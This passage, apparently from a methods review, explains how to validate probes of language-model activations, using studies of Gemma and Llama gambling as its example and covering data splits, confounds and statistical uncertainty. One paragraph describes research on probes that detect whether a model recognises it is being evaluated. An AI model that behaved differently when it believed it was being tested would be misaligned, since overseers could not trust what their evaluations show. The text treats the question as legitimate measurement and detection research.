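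The gain from raw activations is the same under both splits, which is the study's best evidence that Gemma's activation vector contains information about the coming bet that the record of the game lacks. The SAE features evidently don't encode this information in a form the probe can use in new states. The SAE may have failed to reconstruct that part of the vector, or the selection may have picked the wrong features. For example, a feature that fires in one common state where Gemma happens to bet heavily could be among the 200 selected but not help predict bets in other states. Fitting a probe to the SAE's reconstruction of the vector, without selecting features, would help distinguish these explanations.

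These results come from one model and one game, and the paper gives no margin of error for the gains. It also doesn't define "state", which makes the split by state hard to judge. If states were grouped by exact balances, the split was lenient, and it counts more heavily against the features that their gain nearly disappeared. The steady results from the raw activations would also be less impressive, because their probe could have relied on near neighbours. If the groups were coarse, both conclusions would be reversed. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the split by state kept games whole. The short record's score rose slightly under that split, from 0.1400 to 0.1452, so withholding states did not make the task harder for every probe.

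### Withholding a state and a context together

The same state can occur in many contexts, and each context includes many states. For example, a balance of $60 in round 4 after two losses can occur with or without an instruction to set a target. A probe can therefore memorise the model's usual choices in particular states, in particular contexts, or both. If a split holds out only states or only contexts, the probe can still rely on what it memorised about the other.

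Suppose half of the variance in a model's bet size comes from habits specific to individual states and half from habits specific to individual prompts, with no pattern across states or across prompts. A probe tested on new states with familiar prompts can reach an R² of 0.5 by identifying the prompt, and it can reach the same score on new prompts with familiar states by identifying the state. A study could therefore report 0.5 on both tests even though the expected score is about zero when the state and prompt are both new.

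A block design tests all the combinations. Divide the states into five blocks and the prompts into four, withhold one block of each, and fit the probe to the rows that belong to neither. If the rows are spread evenly, they fall into four cells:

| | Prompt in the training data | Prompt withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **State in the training data** | 60% of rows, for fitting, with some games kept back as a test | 20%, testing new instructions in familiar situations |
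| **State withheld** | 15%, testing new situations under familiar instructions | 5%, testing both at once |

Repeating this for all 20 pairs of blocks gives every row one prediction from a probe trained on neither its state nor its prompt. Each probe trains on only 60% of the data, compared with 80% in an ordinary five-fold split. This difference affects comparisons between the cells and results from other splits, but not comparisons among the cells, because the same probe produces all four scores.

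In the lower left cell, a test row can come from a game whose other rounds are in the training set, because each game runs under a single prompt but passes through many states. To prevent this, researchers would have to withhold some games entirely. This overlap can't occur in the lower right cell, because withholding a prompt also withholds every game played under it.

In free play, some combinations of state and prompt are also likely to occur more often than others. Lee and colleagues found that goal-setting instructions make games last longer, so late rounds are more common under those prompts. Some states may never occur under a cautious prompt. Writing the states by hand and presenting each one under every prompt avoids these gaps, but it also means testing some situations that the model would rarely reach by itself.

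### New combinations of familiar instructions

Lee and colleagues withheld whole prompt conditions, but they report no score with states and prompts withheld together. The label was the yes-or-no version of loss chasing. They read Gemma at layer 24 and Llama at layer 16, so the scores for withheld conditions aren't comparable with those from layer 22.

| R² with prompt conditions withheld | Slot machine | Investment | Mystery wheel |
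|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.228 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| Llama | 0.326 | 0.061 | 0.314 |

All six scores are well above those the same procedure gives on shuffled labels. Withholding prompts seems to lower the scores only slightly on the slot machine. In a separate check on the same label at the same layers, with no prompts withheld, Gemma scored 0.246 and Llama 0.345.

The slot machine's 32 conditions are all the on-off combinations of five additions to one basic prompt: instructions to set your own target, maximise your reward and look for a hidden pattern, and statements of the payout size and the chance of winning. A withheld prompt can therefore consist entirely of sentences that appear in the training set in other combinations. The scores show that the probe works on new combinations of familiar instructions. To test it on a new instruction, researchers could train on the 16 conditions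 without the target-setting sentence and test on the 16 that have it. The study fitted separate probes with and without that sentence, but this doesn't test a new instruction because each probe was fitted and tested on the same kind of prompt.

Some parts of the context never varied. Every slot-machine prompt printed in the paper offers "Bet" as option 1 and "Stop playing" as option 2. No split of such data can show whether a probe has learned an option's position rather than its meaning. Testing that would require swapping the order in half of the games.

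### When the label comes with its own format

The problem is worse if each label occurs in only one context. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether the activations of Qwen3-14B distinguish three kinds of reasoning. They represented each kind with 250 questions from a different public dataset: logic puzzles for deduction, school science questions for induction, and, for abduction, questions in which the model picks the better explanation of two observations. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out questions.

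A probe trained to identify the dataset would also score 100%, because each label corresponds to exactly one dataset. Cross-validation can't distinguish the two probes, since every fold contains questions from all three datasets. Withholding a dataset doesn't help either, because without the logic puzzles, for example, the training data has no examples of deduction. The number of options identifies the explanation dataset, which has two per question while the others have four, but the probe remained nearly perfect on the two four-option datasets alone. Vocabulary and subject matter are probably enough to tell a science question from a logic puzzle.

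Sahoo and colleagues then predicted each activation vector from the dataset, the number of options and the response length, subtracted the prediction, and fitted the probe to what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains all of the separation.

That conclusion is too strong. Each kind of reasoning comes from its own dataset, so subtracting each dataset's average vector also subtracts the average vector for that kind of reasoning. This leaves a linear probe almost nothing to detect, so its accuracy would have dropped to chance even if Qwen had a clear internal marker for deduction. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the step may remove genuine signal, and they suggest that future work subtract only the effects of option count and response length. Their experiment can't rule out separate kinds of reasoning, though it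 does establish that a perfect score from this design is no evidence for them.

A gambling study can easily have the same problem. If a researcher collects all the examples of betting under a prompt that encourages risk and all the examples of stopping under a prompt that urges caution, the label always matches the prompt, and subtracting the effect of the prompt would also remove any sign of the choice. Deconfounding works only if the model makes both choices under each prompt.

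The better solution is to collect data in which the format doesn't predict the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or is in ordinary use. Test questions usually look like benchmark items, while ordinary requests are casual, so a probe trained on that contrast can get close to 100% by detecting the style. The study adds the two missing combinations, test questions in a casual style and ordinary requests in a benchmark style. It also matches the lengths of the casual requests to those of the benchmark questions and removes leftovers such as "Answer:" fields. When the probe for Llama-3.1-8B trains on all four combinations, style no longer predicts the label. The original and rewritten versions of a question have to stay on the same side of the train-test split, or the probe can recognise the question.

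Baselines need to be tested on the same held-out data as probes. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes to grade language learners' proficiency from their writing. On texts from the collections used in training, the probes averaged a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.587, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true grades and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On other collections, their performance dropped by 37.9%, but their lead over the baseline fell by about 70%, from 0.141 to 0.043. The drop in score alone would therefore have understated how much of their advantage they lost. The paper's suspected explanation is that the probes had picked up the language and topic of the texts. A gambling study that compared a probe's score on new prompts with a baseline's score on the old ones could not separate the difficulty of the new prompts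 from the value of the probe.

### From one game to another

Withholding a whole task is the strictest of these splits. Each of Lee and colleagues' sparse-feature probes had a negative R² on every game except the one it was fitted to. A probe fitted to risky play on the slot machine treated the same features as signs of safe play on the mystery wheel, although the two games' feature lists overlapped heavily.

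A probe can have a negative R² on a new task just because its predictions are shifted by a constant. Suppose the labels in the new game have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the probe orders every decision correctly, but all of its predictions are 0.3 too high. Its R² is 1 − 0.09/0.04 = −1.25, and subtracting 0.3 from each prediction would fix it. Studies of transfer should therefore also report a rank-based score, or adjust the probe's constant and scale on a few decisions from the new game. The reversal that Lee and colleagues describe suggests that the problem here is more than a constant shift.

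At first sight, probes on raw activations transfer much better between games. The researchers trained these probes on a different label, whether a game ended in bankruptcy or a voluntary stop, and scored them by AUC. At Gemma's layer 22, a probe fitted to the slot machine reached 0.920 on the mystery wheel, and the reverse transfer reached 0.883. Probes fitted to the investment game reached 0.746 on the slot machine and 0.826 on the mystery wheel. The probes transferred this well even though the weights of the three were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.03 and 0.04. Two probes can agree on most decisions while using quite different weights, because many combinations of the thousands of correlated activation values can capture the same difference.

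The difference between the failed sparse features and the successful raw activations may not come from the representation alone, because the label and the score also changed. A probe could also predict bankruptcy just by detecting a low balance, since games that end in bankruptcy end with one. Such a probe would transfer between any games that print the balance in the prompt.

Lee and colleagues looked directly for a component shared across games. For each game, they subtracted the average activation at voluntary stops from the average activation at bankruptcies. They then combined the directions from two games into one shared direction and tested it on the third. On Gemma, the AUC was 0.80 for the slot machine, 0.74 for the investment game and 0.52 for the mystery wheel, while random directions reached between 0.61 and 0.69. Adding a second shared dimension raised the AUC to 0.91 for the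 mystery wheel but lowered it to 0.60 for the investment game.

Then they removed the balance from the activations and ran the test again with a single shared direction:

| AUC on the withheld game, balance removed | Slot machine | Investment | Mystery wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, shared direction | 0.543 | 0.554 | 0.544 |
| Gemma, random directions | 0.662 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| Llama, shared direction | 0.657 | 0.655 | 0.670 |
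| Llama, random directions | 0.593 | 0.649 | 0.567 |

Gemma's shared direction now does worse than a random one in all three games, so most of the signal its games shared was probably the balance. Llama's shared direction still does slightly better than a random one on the slot machine and the mystery wheel, but barely better on the investment game. The researchers call the shared signal weak and don't recommend it as a monitor. On this evidence, a monitor for a new game would need labelled decisions from that game.

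### Tuning under the same split, and running out of contexts

Researchers often choose the penalty, the number of features, the layer or the threshold for predicting a bet by comparing scores. If they do this on a second split inside the training data, which is called nested selection, the inner split has to withhold the same kind of unit as the outer one. In the example with 100 states, suppose the outer split withholds states but the inner one withholds random rows. A weak penalty scores best on the inner split because it lets the probe memorise states, so the researchers choose it, but memorising doesn't help the probe predict bets in the states withheld by the outer split. The outer score is still a fair score for that probe, but it may be well below what a probe with a better penalty could have scored using the same features.

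Nested splits leave little training data when both states and prompts are withheld. With five blocks of states and four of prompts, the outer split leaves four blocks of states and three of prompts for training, and the inner split leaves three and two, so the inner probe trains on only 30% of the rows. This is a good reason to fix the settings in advance, as Lee and colleagues did with the penalty and the number of features. But they compared layers using splits by game, and the best layer for new games may not be the best for new states or prompts.

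Sometimes there are too few contexts to withhold. The investment game has four prompts, so withholding one leaves three for training, and each score depends on a single test prompt. Llama's score of 0.061 in that game could reflect a signal tied to particular prompts, or it could reflect a shortage of data, since only 865 of its investment decisions follow a loss. The 32 slot-machine conditions are combinations of five additions, so they provide far fewer than 32 independent contexts. A withheld context can also be useless as a test if the model hardly varies its choice there. For example, the AUC is undefined for a prompt under which the model never stops.

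Rewording the prompts can supply more contexts, as long as all versions of a prompt stay on the same side of the split. If rewording isn't possible, researchers can report the score for each context separately and limit their claim to the contexts they tried. Tasks are even scarcer than contexts. Three games allow only three tests on a withheld game, which is enough to show that a probe can fail to transfer but too few to show that it would work on gambling games in general.

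## Stating how uncertain the result is

Lee and colleagues' probe for betting aggression has an R² of 0.167 on Gemma's slot machine games. The score would differ somewhat if they ran the games again, and it could change much more under new prompts. The margin of error has to cover the kind of change the claim is about, so a claim about new prompts needs a margin that includes variation between prompts.

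### 12,246 decisions from 1,596 games

The score is based on 12,246 decisions, but these come from only 1,596 games, or about 7.7 per game. Rounds of the same game share a prompt, early luck and often a betting pattern. If Gemma sets a $200 target in round 1 and bets heavily to reach it, the probe may underestimate every later bet in that game for the same reason. These related errors carry less information than the same number of errors from separate games.

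Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For clusters of m rows whose values have a correlation of ρ within a cluster,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

effective sample size = number of rows / design effect

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 6.7 × 0.3, or about 3.0. The 12,246 decisions are then equivalent to about 4,100 independent ones, and the standard error grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Here ρ is the correlation within a game of the probe's squared errors, because the score averages those errors. Bets within a game can be very similar while the errors are nearly independent, if the probe predicts what the bets have in common.

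The Llama slot-machine data has 45,551 decisions, nearly four times as many as Gemma's, but they come from about the same number of games, so each game contributes about 28.5 on average. With the same ρ, the design effect is 9.2 and the effective sample is about 4,900, only a fifth more than Gemma's. However long a game lasts, it can't provide more information than 1/ρ independent decisions, or 3.3 here. A researcher who wants a more precise score should therefore run more games rather than longer ones.

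The formula also assumes that all games have the same length. When lengths vary, the long games contribute most of the rows and the design effect is larger, so 4,100 is probably too high.

### Resampling whole games

The bootstrap gives an interval without a guess at ρ. Applied to games, it has four steps:

1. Collect a held-out prediction for every decision, from a probe that did not train on that game.
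2. Draw 1,596 games at random with replacement, and take all the rounds of each one. Some games will appear more than once, and about 37% won't appear at all.
3. Compute R² on the rows drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

This version treats the fitted probes as fixed. To include variation from the training data, researchers have to refit everything in each draw, including the deconfounding and the choice of features. All copies of a game must then stay in the same fold, or the probe will train on its own test rows.

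Lee and colleagues bootstrapped games in this way for their behavioural results. For example, the instruction to set a goal raised the share of the balance staked by 0.050, with a 95% interval from 0.037 to 0.063. They also fitted a regression for bankruptcy that treated each model as a cluster. Its nominal p-value for the goal instruction was about 0.000003, but they rightly relied on it only for the direction of the effect, because two models are too few to estimate how much models differ.

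If the claim is that the features predict bets under new instructions, the bootstrap should resample whole prompt conditions. Gemma's slot machine data has 32 conditions, with about 383 decisions each. At that size, a within-condition correlation of 0.02 gives a design effect of 8.6 and an effective sample of about 1,400 decisions. A correlation of 0.05 reduces the effective sample to about 610. Step 2 of the bootstrap then draws 32 conditions with all their games, and the predictions for each condition have to come from a probe that was not trained on it.

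A bootstrap with so few clusters also tends to give intervals that are too narrow. The investment game has four prompts, and drawing four with replacement can produce only 35 different sets, which is too few for a sensible interval. Resampling the slot machine's 32 conditions accounts for new mixtures of the same five prompt additions, but not for untested instructions.

### Why the spread over five folds is too small

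For the probe scores, Lee and colleagues report 0.167 ± 0.006. The 0.006 is the standard deviation of the five fold scores, about 0.013, divided by √5. Because all decisions from a game are in the same fold, this figure reflects the clustering of decisions within games. But dividing by √5 is correct only if the five scores are independent.

The five scores aren't independent, because the training sets overlap. Each probe trains on four fifths of the data, and any two probes share three quarters of their training rows. Each test fold is also training data for the other four probes. A few unusual games can therefore raise or lower all five scores together, and the spread between the scores doesn't reflect a shift they all share.

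Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of a cross-validation score for every distribution of data. That variance depends on how much the errors on single examples vary and how strongly errors are correlated, both within a fold and between folds. One run of cross-validation produces only one average score, which is not enough to estimate how much that average would vary. Repeating the procedure with new folds doesn't solve the problem, because the repeats use the same data. In simulations with outliers, they found that the correlation between folds contributed about as much to the variance as the single-example errors did, so ignoring the correlations could produce an error as large as the variance itself.

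A rough correction is still better than none, and the usual one comes from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. If s² is the variance of the scores over J splits, the usual variance of their mean is s²/J. The corrected variance is

(1/J + n_test / n_train) · s²

With five folds, the term in brackets is 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45 instead of 0.20. The variance grows by a factor of 2.25 and the standard error by 1.5, so 0.167 ± 0.006 becomes 0.167 ± 0.009.

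The extra term comes from Nadeau and Bengio's approximation that the correlation between two scores equals the test set's share of the data, which is one fifth here. They derived the formula for repeated random splits, whose test sets can overlap, so it's only a guide for five-fold cross-validation. In their simulations on a letter-recognition task, the uncorrected test rejected true null hypotheses far more often than the intended 10% of the time. The corrected test rejected them close to 10% of the time or slightly less often.

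Because there are only five scores, the 95% interval extends 2.78 corrected standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96, which gives 0.142 to 0.192. The uncorrected standard error with a multiplier of 1.96 would have given 0.155 to 0.179, less than half as wide. Even the wider interval applies only to new games under the same 32 prompts.

### Testing against shuffled labels

A permutation test checks whether the probe scores higher than it would if the features were unrelated to the label. Researchers shuffle the labels, rerun the whole analysis and record the score. They repeat this many times to get a distribution of chance scores, called the null distribution, and compare the real score with it.

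The shuffle should move the labels of a whole game together, as Lee and colleagues did, using 200 shuffles for each score. Shuffling single decisions would break up runs of similar bets, so the shuffled data would behave like 12,246 independent decisions and the chance scores would vary too little. Games of different lengths need an extra rule, such as exchanging labels only between games with the same number of rounds.

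Researchers also have to repeat the deconfounding and feature selection for each shuffle. If a mistake lets the feature selection use the test labels, rerunning it for every shuffle inflates the shuffled scores too, which reveals the mistake. If the researchers instead choose the features once, using the real labels, and shuffle afterwards, the mistake inflates only the score on the real labels, and the leak looks like a signal.

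The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The added 1 counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be lower than 1 / (number of shuffles + 1). The minimum is about 0.005 with 200 shuffles and about 0.048 with 20. In one check, Lee and colleagues compared four scores with 20 controls each and got p = 0.048 every time. That is the strongest result 20 controls allow, even though it looks like one that barely passed. For withheld prompt conditions they report p = 0.032, which is the minimum for 30 shuffles.

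How the labels are shuffled determines what the test can detect. For the 20 controls, the researchers shuffled labels within games and within bands of similar balance. A probe that only distinguished high-risk games from low-risk ones should score about as well on the shuffled labels, because each game keeps the same set of labels. On Gemma's slot machine, the probe for the yes-or-no version of loss chasing scored 0.246 with the real labels, while the controls averaged −0.065. The probe therefore seems to detect the rounds within a game in which the share staked rises.

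### Better than chance, but perhaps no better than the mean

Seventeen of the study's 18 scores at layer 22 beat all of their shuffled versions. Three of those 17 are nevertheless less than twice their own fold error:

| R² at layer 22 | Score | Fold error | Twice the corrected error | Permutation p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, investment, loss chasing | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Gemma, investment, extreme betting | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
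| Llama, investment, loss chasing | 0.021 | 0.045 | 0.135 | 0.005 |
| Gemma, mystery wheel, extreme betting | −0.022 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| Gemma, slot machine, betting aggression | 0.167 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.005 |

(The fourth column applies the factor of 1.5. A p-value of 0.005 is the floor.)

The two tests are compatible because the chance scores are centred below zero. A probe that fits 200 weights to shuffled labels learns noise, and it usually predicts held-out data worse than the mean would. In the tests with withheld prompts, the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores lay between −0.061 and −0.006, depending on the model and game. A score of 0.007 can therefore be higher in every comparison with shuffled scores and still be indistinguishable from zero.

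So a low permutation p-value is evidence that the features and the label are related, but not that the probe predicts better than guessing the mean. Lee and colleagues therefore count a score as recovered only if it beats the null and exceeds twice its fold error. The remaining 14 scores are all more than eight times their fold errors, so the correction for overlapping training sets doesn't disqualify any of them.

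### The difference between two probes

Many claims are about how much better one probe predicts than another, such as a probe on SAE features compared with one on the record of the game. Two probes tested on the same decisions tend to do badly on the same games, so much of the uncertainty in their scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

On Gemma's slot machine, the features score 0.167 and the short game record scores 0.140. Suppose each score has a standard error of 0.009. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.013, and the gap of 0.027 would be about twice that. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be 0.004, and the gap would be nearly seven times that. Checking whether the two scores' separate intervals overlap can therefore miss a clear difference.

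In a bootstrap, researchers can fix this by computing both scores on each resampled set of games and recording the difference. With folds, they can take the difference within each fold and apply the factor of 1.5, since Nadeau and Bengio also derived their correction for differences between methods.

With enough data, even a gain too small to matter will be statistically distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues address this by setting a margin of 0.017 in advance, but the margin should be compared with the interval around the estimate as well as the estimate itself. If the features' gain of 0.0024 in new states had a standard error of 0.005, an interval of two standard errors either side would end at about 0.012, below the margin, and we could conclude that the gain is too small to matter. If the standard error were 0.009, the interval would reach 0.020, and a gain of 0.017 would remain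 possible.

### Picking the best of many scores

The best score from a search is likely to be too high. Suppose five layers all have a true R² of 0.100 and each measured score has an independent error of 0.009. The highest of the five will average about 0.110. Real layers share much of their error, which makes the inflation smaller, but searches often cover several penalties and numbers of features as well, which makes it larger.

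The permutation test can account for the search over layers. For each shuffle, the researchers score every layer and keep the highest score. They then compare the best real score with these maxima. Alternatively, they can test the best-scoring layer on fresh data, as Lee and colleagues did after searching for the best layers at which to alter Llama's activations.

Testing many labels, games or features creates a similar problem. If none of the 131,072 features in Gemma's dictionary were related to the label, about 6,550 would still pass a 5% test. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the study's 18 scores, the threshold becomes 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. This is below the smallest p-value 200 shuffles can give, so no score could have passed, however strong. The study would have needed at least 359 shuffles.

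The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/18, and passes every result up to that rank. At rank 17 the limit is 0.047, so all 17 scores with p-values of 0.005 pass.

Confidence intervals can also be adjusted for multiple comparisons. In a behavioural experiment with six comparisons, Lee and colleagues gave models a sample game played either cautiously or with escalating bets. The escalating example clearly raised the bankruptcy rate in only one comparison, by 31 percentage points, when Gemini-2.5-Flash chose its own bets. The 95% interval for that increase was 18 to 43 points before a Bonferroni adjustment and 13 to 46 points after it, still well above zero.

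### How precise is a flip rate?

An experiment that changes the model's activations produces a count of changed answers. Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features from Gemma while it judged factual statements, and 90 of its 800 answers (11.25%) flipped between "True" and "False". The Wilson interval for this rate runs from 9.2% to 13.6%. This interval is a standard choice for proportions because it stays accurate when they are near zero.

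This interval treats the statements as independent, but they come in categories, and the flip rate varies widely between categories. In a second sample, with 70 statements from each of 12 categories, the rate was 24% for Spanish–English translations, 19% for inventors and zero for two other categories. The overall rate in that sample was 8.1%, which is below the lower end of the first interval. The different mix of categories is a likely reason.

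For the 840 statements of this balanced sample, the Wilson interval is 6.4% to 10.1%. This interval is appropriate if the claim concerns only these 12 categories. If the claim concerns factual statements in general, the sample size is the number of categories. The 12 rates have a standard deviation of 8.0 points, so their mean has a standard error of 8.0/√12, or 2.3 points, and the 95% interval is about 3% to 13%. This corresponds to a design effect of about 6. Even 12 overstates the number of independent categories, since they are six topics, each in a plain and a negated form. Categories with no flips also need an interval, because zero flips in 70 statements is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

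A flip rate also combines changes in opposite directions. Of the 90 flips, 86 went from "True" to "False" and 4 went the other way, so the share of "True" answers fell by 82/800, or 10.25 points. Because each statement is its own control, the interval for this fall depends on the two counts of flips. It runs from about 8.0 to 12.5 points. For a gambling model, the corresponding figure is the change in the share of bets.

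Tiwari and colleagues took the higher-scoring of the two words as the model's answer, so no answers would have flipped without an intervention. When a model samples its words, its answers can also flip by chance. If it bets with a probability of 0.7, two independent samples from the same prompt will differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A study of sampled bets therefore has to rerun the unmodified model and compare its flip rate with the rate under the intervention, or compare the share of bets with and without the intervention.

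The floor on p-values also applies when researchers compare an intervention with random directions of the same size. Lee and colleagues used 20 random directions in their main experiment on Gemma and five in the one on Llama. Five directions can't give a p-value below 1/6, so they instead report how many standard deviations the real effect is from the random ones. A standard deviation estimated from five values is uncertain by about a third, and Lee and colleagues rightly call the scores from their smaller sets coarse.

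### What repeating with new seeds measures

Papers often report a mean and standard deviation over several random seeds. Tiwari and colleagues repeated their removal of the 16 features with five seeds and 600 statements per seed, and found a flip rate of 12.1% ± 1.0%. The 1.0% measures only the variation caused by what changed between seeds, not the full uncertainty of the result.

The reported standard deviation across seeds seems to reflect mainly the choice of statements. If each seed draws 600 statements at random from the study's pool of 1,600, the rate should vary by about 1.05 points from sampling alone, almost exactly the reported figure. The model, dictionary, prompt template and pool of statements were the same each time, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how the rate would change with new topics or a retrained SAE.

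Dividing the standard deviation across seeds by √5 would understate the uncertainty even more. The result, about 0.45 points, measures how precisely the average over seeds is known, and a researcher could make it as small as they liked by running more seeds on the same 1,600 statements. A ridge probe has a single best set of weights for given data, so the seed would change only the assignment of games to folds and the random forest. The ridge probe's score could be nearly identical over a hundred seeds and still depend heavily on a few unusual games.

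## Why a feature can predict a choice without causing it

A feature can reliably predict whether a model will bet without causing it to bet. This is true even if the prediction holds up on new games, new states and new prompts, and its accuracy exceeds the baseline by much more than the margin of error. Concluding from these results that the feature causes the bet requires assuming that only a cause of the choice could predict it so reliably, and that assumption is false however carefully the data are split.

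Researchers who probed language models raised this problem before SAEs became common. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang distinguished what an activation encodes from what the probe itself learns in training. The distinction matters because a probe can learn labels that have no pattern, as it did in the earlier example of 100 states with coin-toss choices. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues tested what the model uses by removing the information a probe had identified and measuring the model's behaviour afterwards. According to Tiwari and colleagues' summary, they found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task. Belinkov also distinguished encoded from used information in *Probing Classifiers* (2022).

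### A shared cause, a copied choice and a redundant pair

The model in the earlier example stops in 80% of its low-balance rounds and bets in 80% of its high-balance rounds. Over 50 decisions at each balance, a feature that fires whenever the balance is low correctly predicts 80 of the 100 choices.

If the later layers get the balance directly from its tokens in the prompt and never use the feature, deleting the feature changes none of the 100 choices. The balance causes both the feature's value and the bet, and the feature has no other connection to the bet.

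Controlling for the balance reveals this confound, if the researcher thinks to do it. The feature is on in all 50 low-balance decisions, so it can't distinguish the 40 stops from the 10 bets. But if the shared cause were something nobody measured, such as how reckless the prompt sounds, the correlation would remain.

A feature that only copies a choice the model has already made is harder to detect. Suppose the choice is settled by layer 10, and one direction in the activation vector carries the result to the output. A feature at layer 20 fires whenever that direction indicates a bet, but the feature's own decoder direction affects something else, such as the sentence in which the model will explain its bet. This feature predicts all 100 choices, including the 10 bets at a low balance. Removing the effects of balance, round, history and prompt from the label doesn't eliminate the correlation,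 because the feature still tracks the choice within every combination of them. Only controlling for the choice itself would do that, and researchers can't because the choice is the label. Yet deleting the feature would change only the explanation that follows the bet.

Redundancy leads to the opposite mistake. Features A and B both equal 1 when the model is about to bet and 0 otherwise. The later layers compute the score 2A + 2B − 1, and the model bets if the score is positive. On a decision where it would normally bet:

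| Features left in place | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | bet |
| B only | 1 | bet |
| A only | 1 | bet |
| neither | −1 | stop |

Deleting feature A or feature B alone changes no choices, but deleting both makes the model stop every time it would have bet. A researcher who tests features one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the choice.

Deleting a feature can change the score even when it doesn't change the choice. If the model samples its answer and the score sets the log-odds of a bet, deleting one feature lowers the probability of betting from 95% to 73%. A study should therefore record the score as well as the number of changed choices. Even this can fail, because if the later layers used the larger of A and B instead of their sum, deleting one would not change the score.

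Prediction alone can't distinguish a feature that merely copies the choice from a redundant pair, A and B, in which either feature is enough to cause it. In both cases, each feature predicts the choice perfectly, keeps its accuracy after deconfounding and changes no choices when deleted by itself. Only deleting A and B together shows that the pair is causal, because the model's choices then change.

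### More decisions of the same kind

Collecting more games wouldn't solve this. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of the point. They consider how a model's output responds to a small, specified change in its activation vector, such as adding a little of one feature's decoder direction.

Ordinary prompts show how the output varies along the directions in which the activations vary. Suppose an intervention moves the activation vector in a direction in which it never varies in the data. Take any function that fits all the observed activations and outputs, and add a slope along that direction. The new function fits the data equally well but predicts a different effect for the intervention. Because the slope can be anything, correlations, differences in means and probe weights computed from those data cannot determine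 the effect's size or even its sign.

The simplest example has two features that always share the same value, and an output equal to the value of the second. A probe on the first feature gets a weight of 1 and predicts the output perfectly. But raising the first feature while leaving the second alone doesn't change the output. The data can't show this because the first feature never changes without the second.

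The proof matters less when a study has many more decisions than the activation vector has entries, since the data may then vary at least slightly in every direction. Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, so their groups had at most 11 prompts and nearly all of each change lay outside the observed directions. A large gambling dataset would reduce this problem, but it would still provide little evidence about what happens when one of two near-identical features changes without the other.

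They also measured the size of the gap in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They compared a linear probe's prediction with one from the model's gradient, the slope of the output with respect to the activations. For features selected by a statistical importance test, the median effect according to the gradient was only 3% to 5% of the probe's weight. When deleting a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%.

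The probe did worse than a coin toss, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. It read only the last token, while the deletions applied to every token after the first. In the GPT-2 and Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had an appreciable effect by the gradient estimate but almost none by the probe estimate, mostly because they never fired at the last token. Guo and colleagues counted a predicted effect of zero as a wrong direction. In a further check, probes that averaged over all positions missed far fewer of these effects but still overstated the effects overall.

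### Probe weights in a linear world

Probe weights can mislead even when every relationship is linear and the probe is the best one possible. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show this with two measurement channels. The first contains the signal of interest plus noise, and the second contains only the same noise. Here is their example with numbers, where x₁ and x₂ are two entries of an activation vector and the noise might reflect the length of the prompt:

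| Coming choice | Signal | Noise | x₁ = signal + noise | x₂ = noise | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| bet | 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| stop | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| stop | −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The sign of x₁ gives the right choice in only two of the four rows, because the noise is larger than the signal. The difference x₁ − x₂ gives the right choice in all four, because subtracting x₂ cancels the noise. The best probe therefore has the weights (1, −1). It weights x₂ as heavily as x₁, although x₂ takes the same values before bets as before stops.

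The uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In a second example from the same paper, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the other 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92, and it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

The weights (1, −1) are the readout direction, which is the best way to combine the entries for prediction. The difference-of-means direction shows which entries differ on average between the two choices. It is the average activation before bets, (1, 0), minus the average before stops, (−1, 0). The result is (2, 0), which correctly leaves out x₂.

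Haufe and colleagues call these the filter and the pattern, and give a formula for getting from one to the other:

a = Σ_x w / Var(w · x)

Here w is the readout direction, a is the pattern and Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the table, x₁ has a variance of 10, x₂ has a variance of 9, and their covariance is 9. Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) gives (10 − 9, 9 − 9), or (1, 0). Dividing by the variance of x₁ − x₂, which is 1, leaves the pattern as (1, 0), which points the same way as the difference of means.

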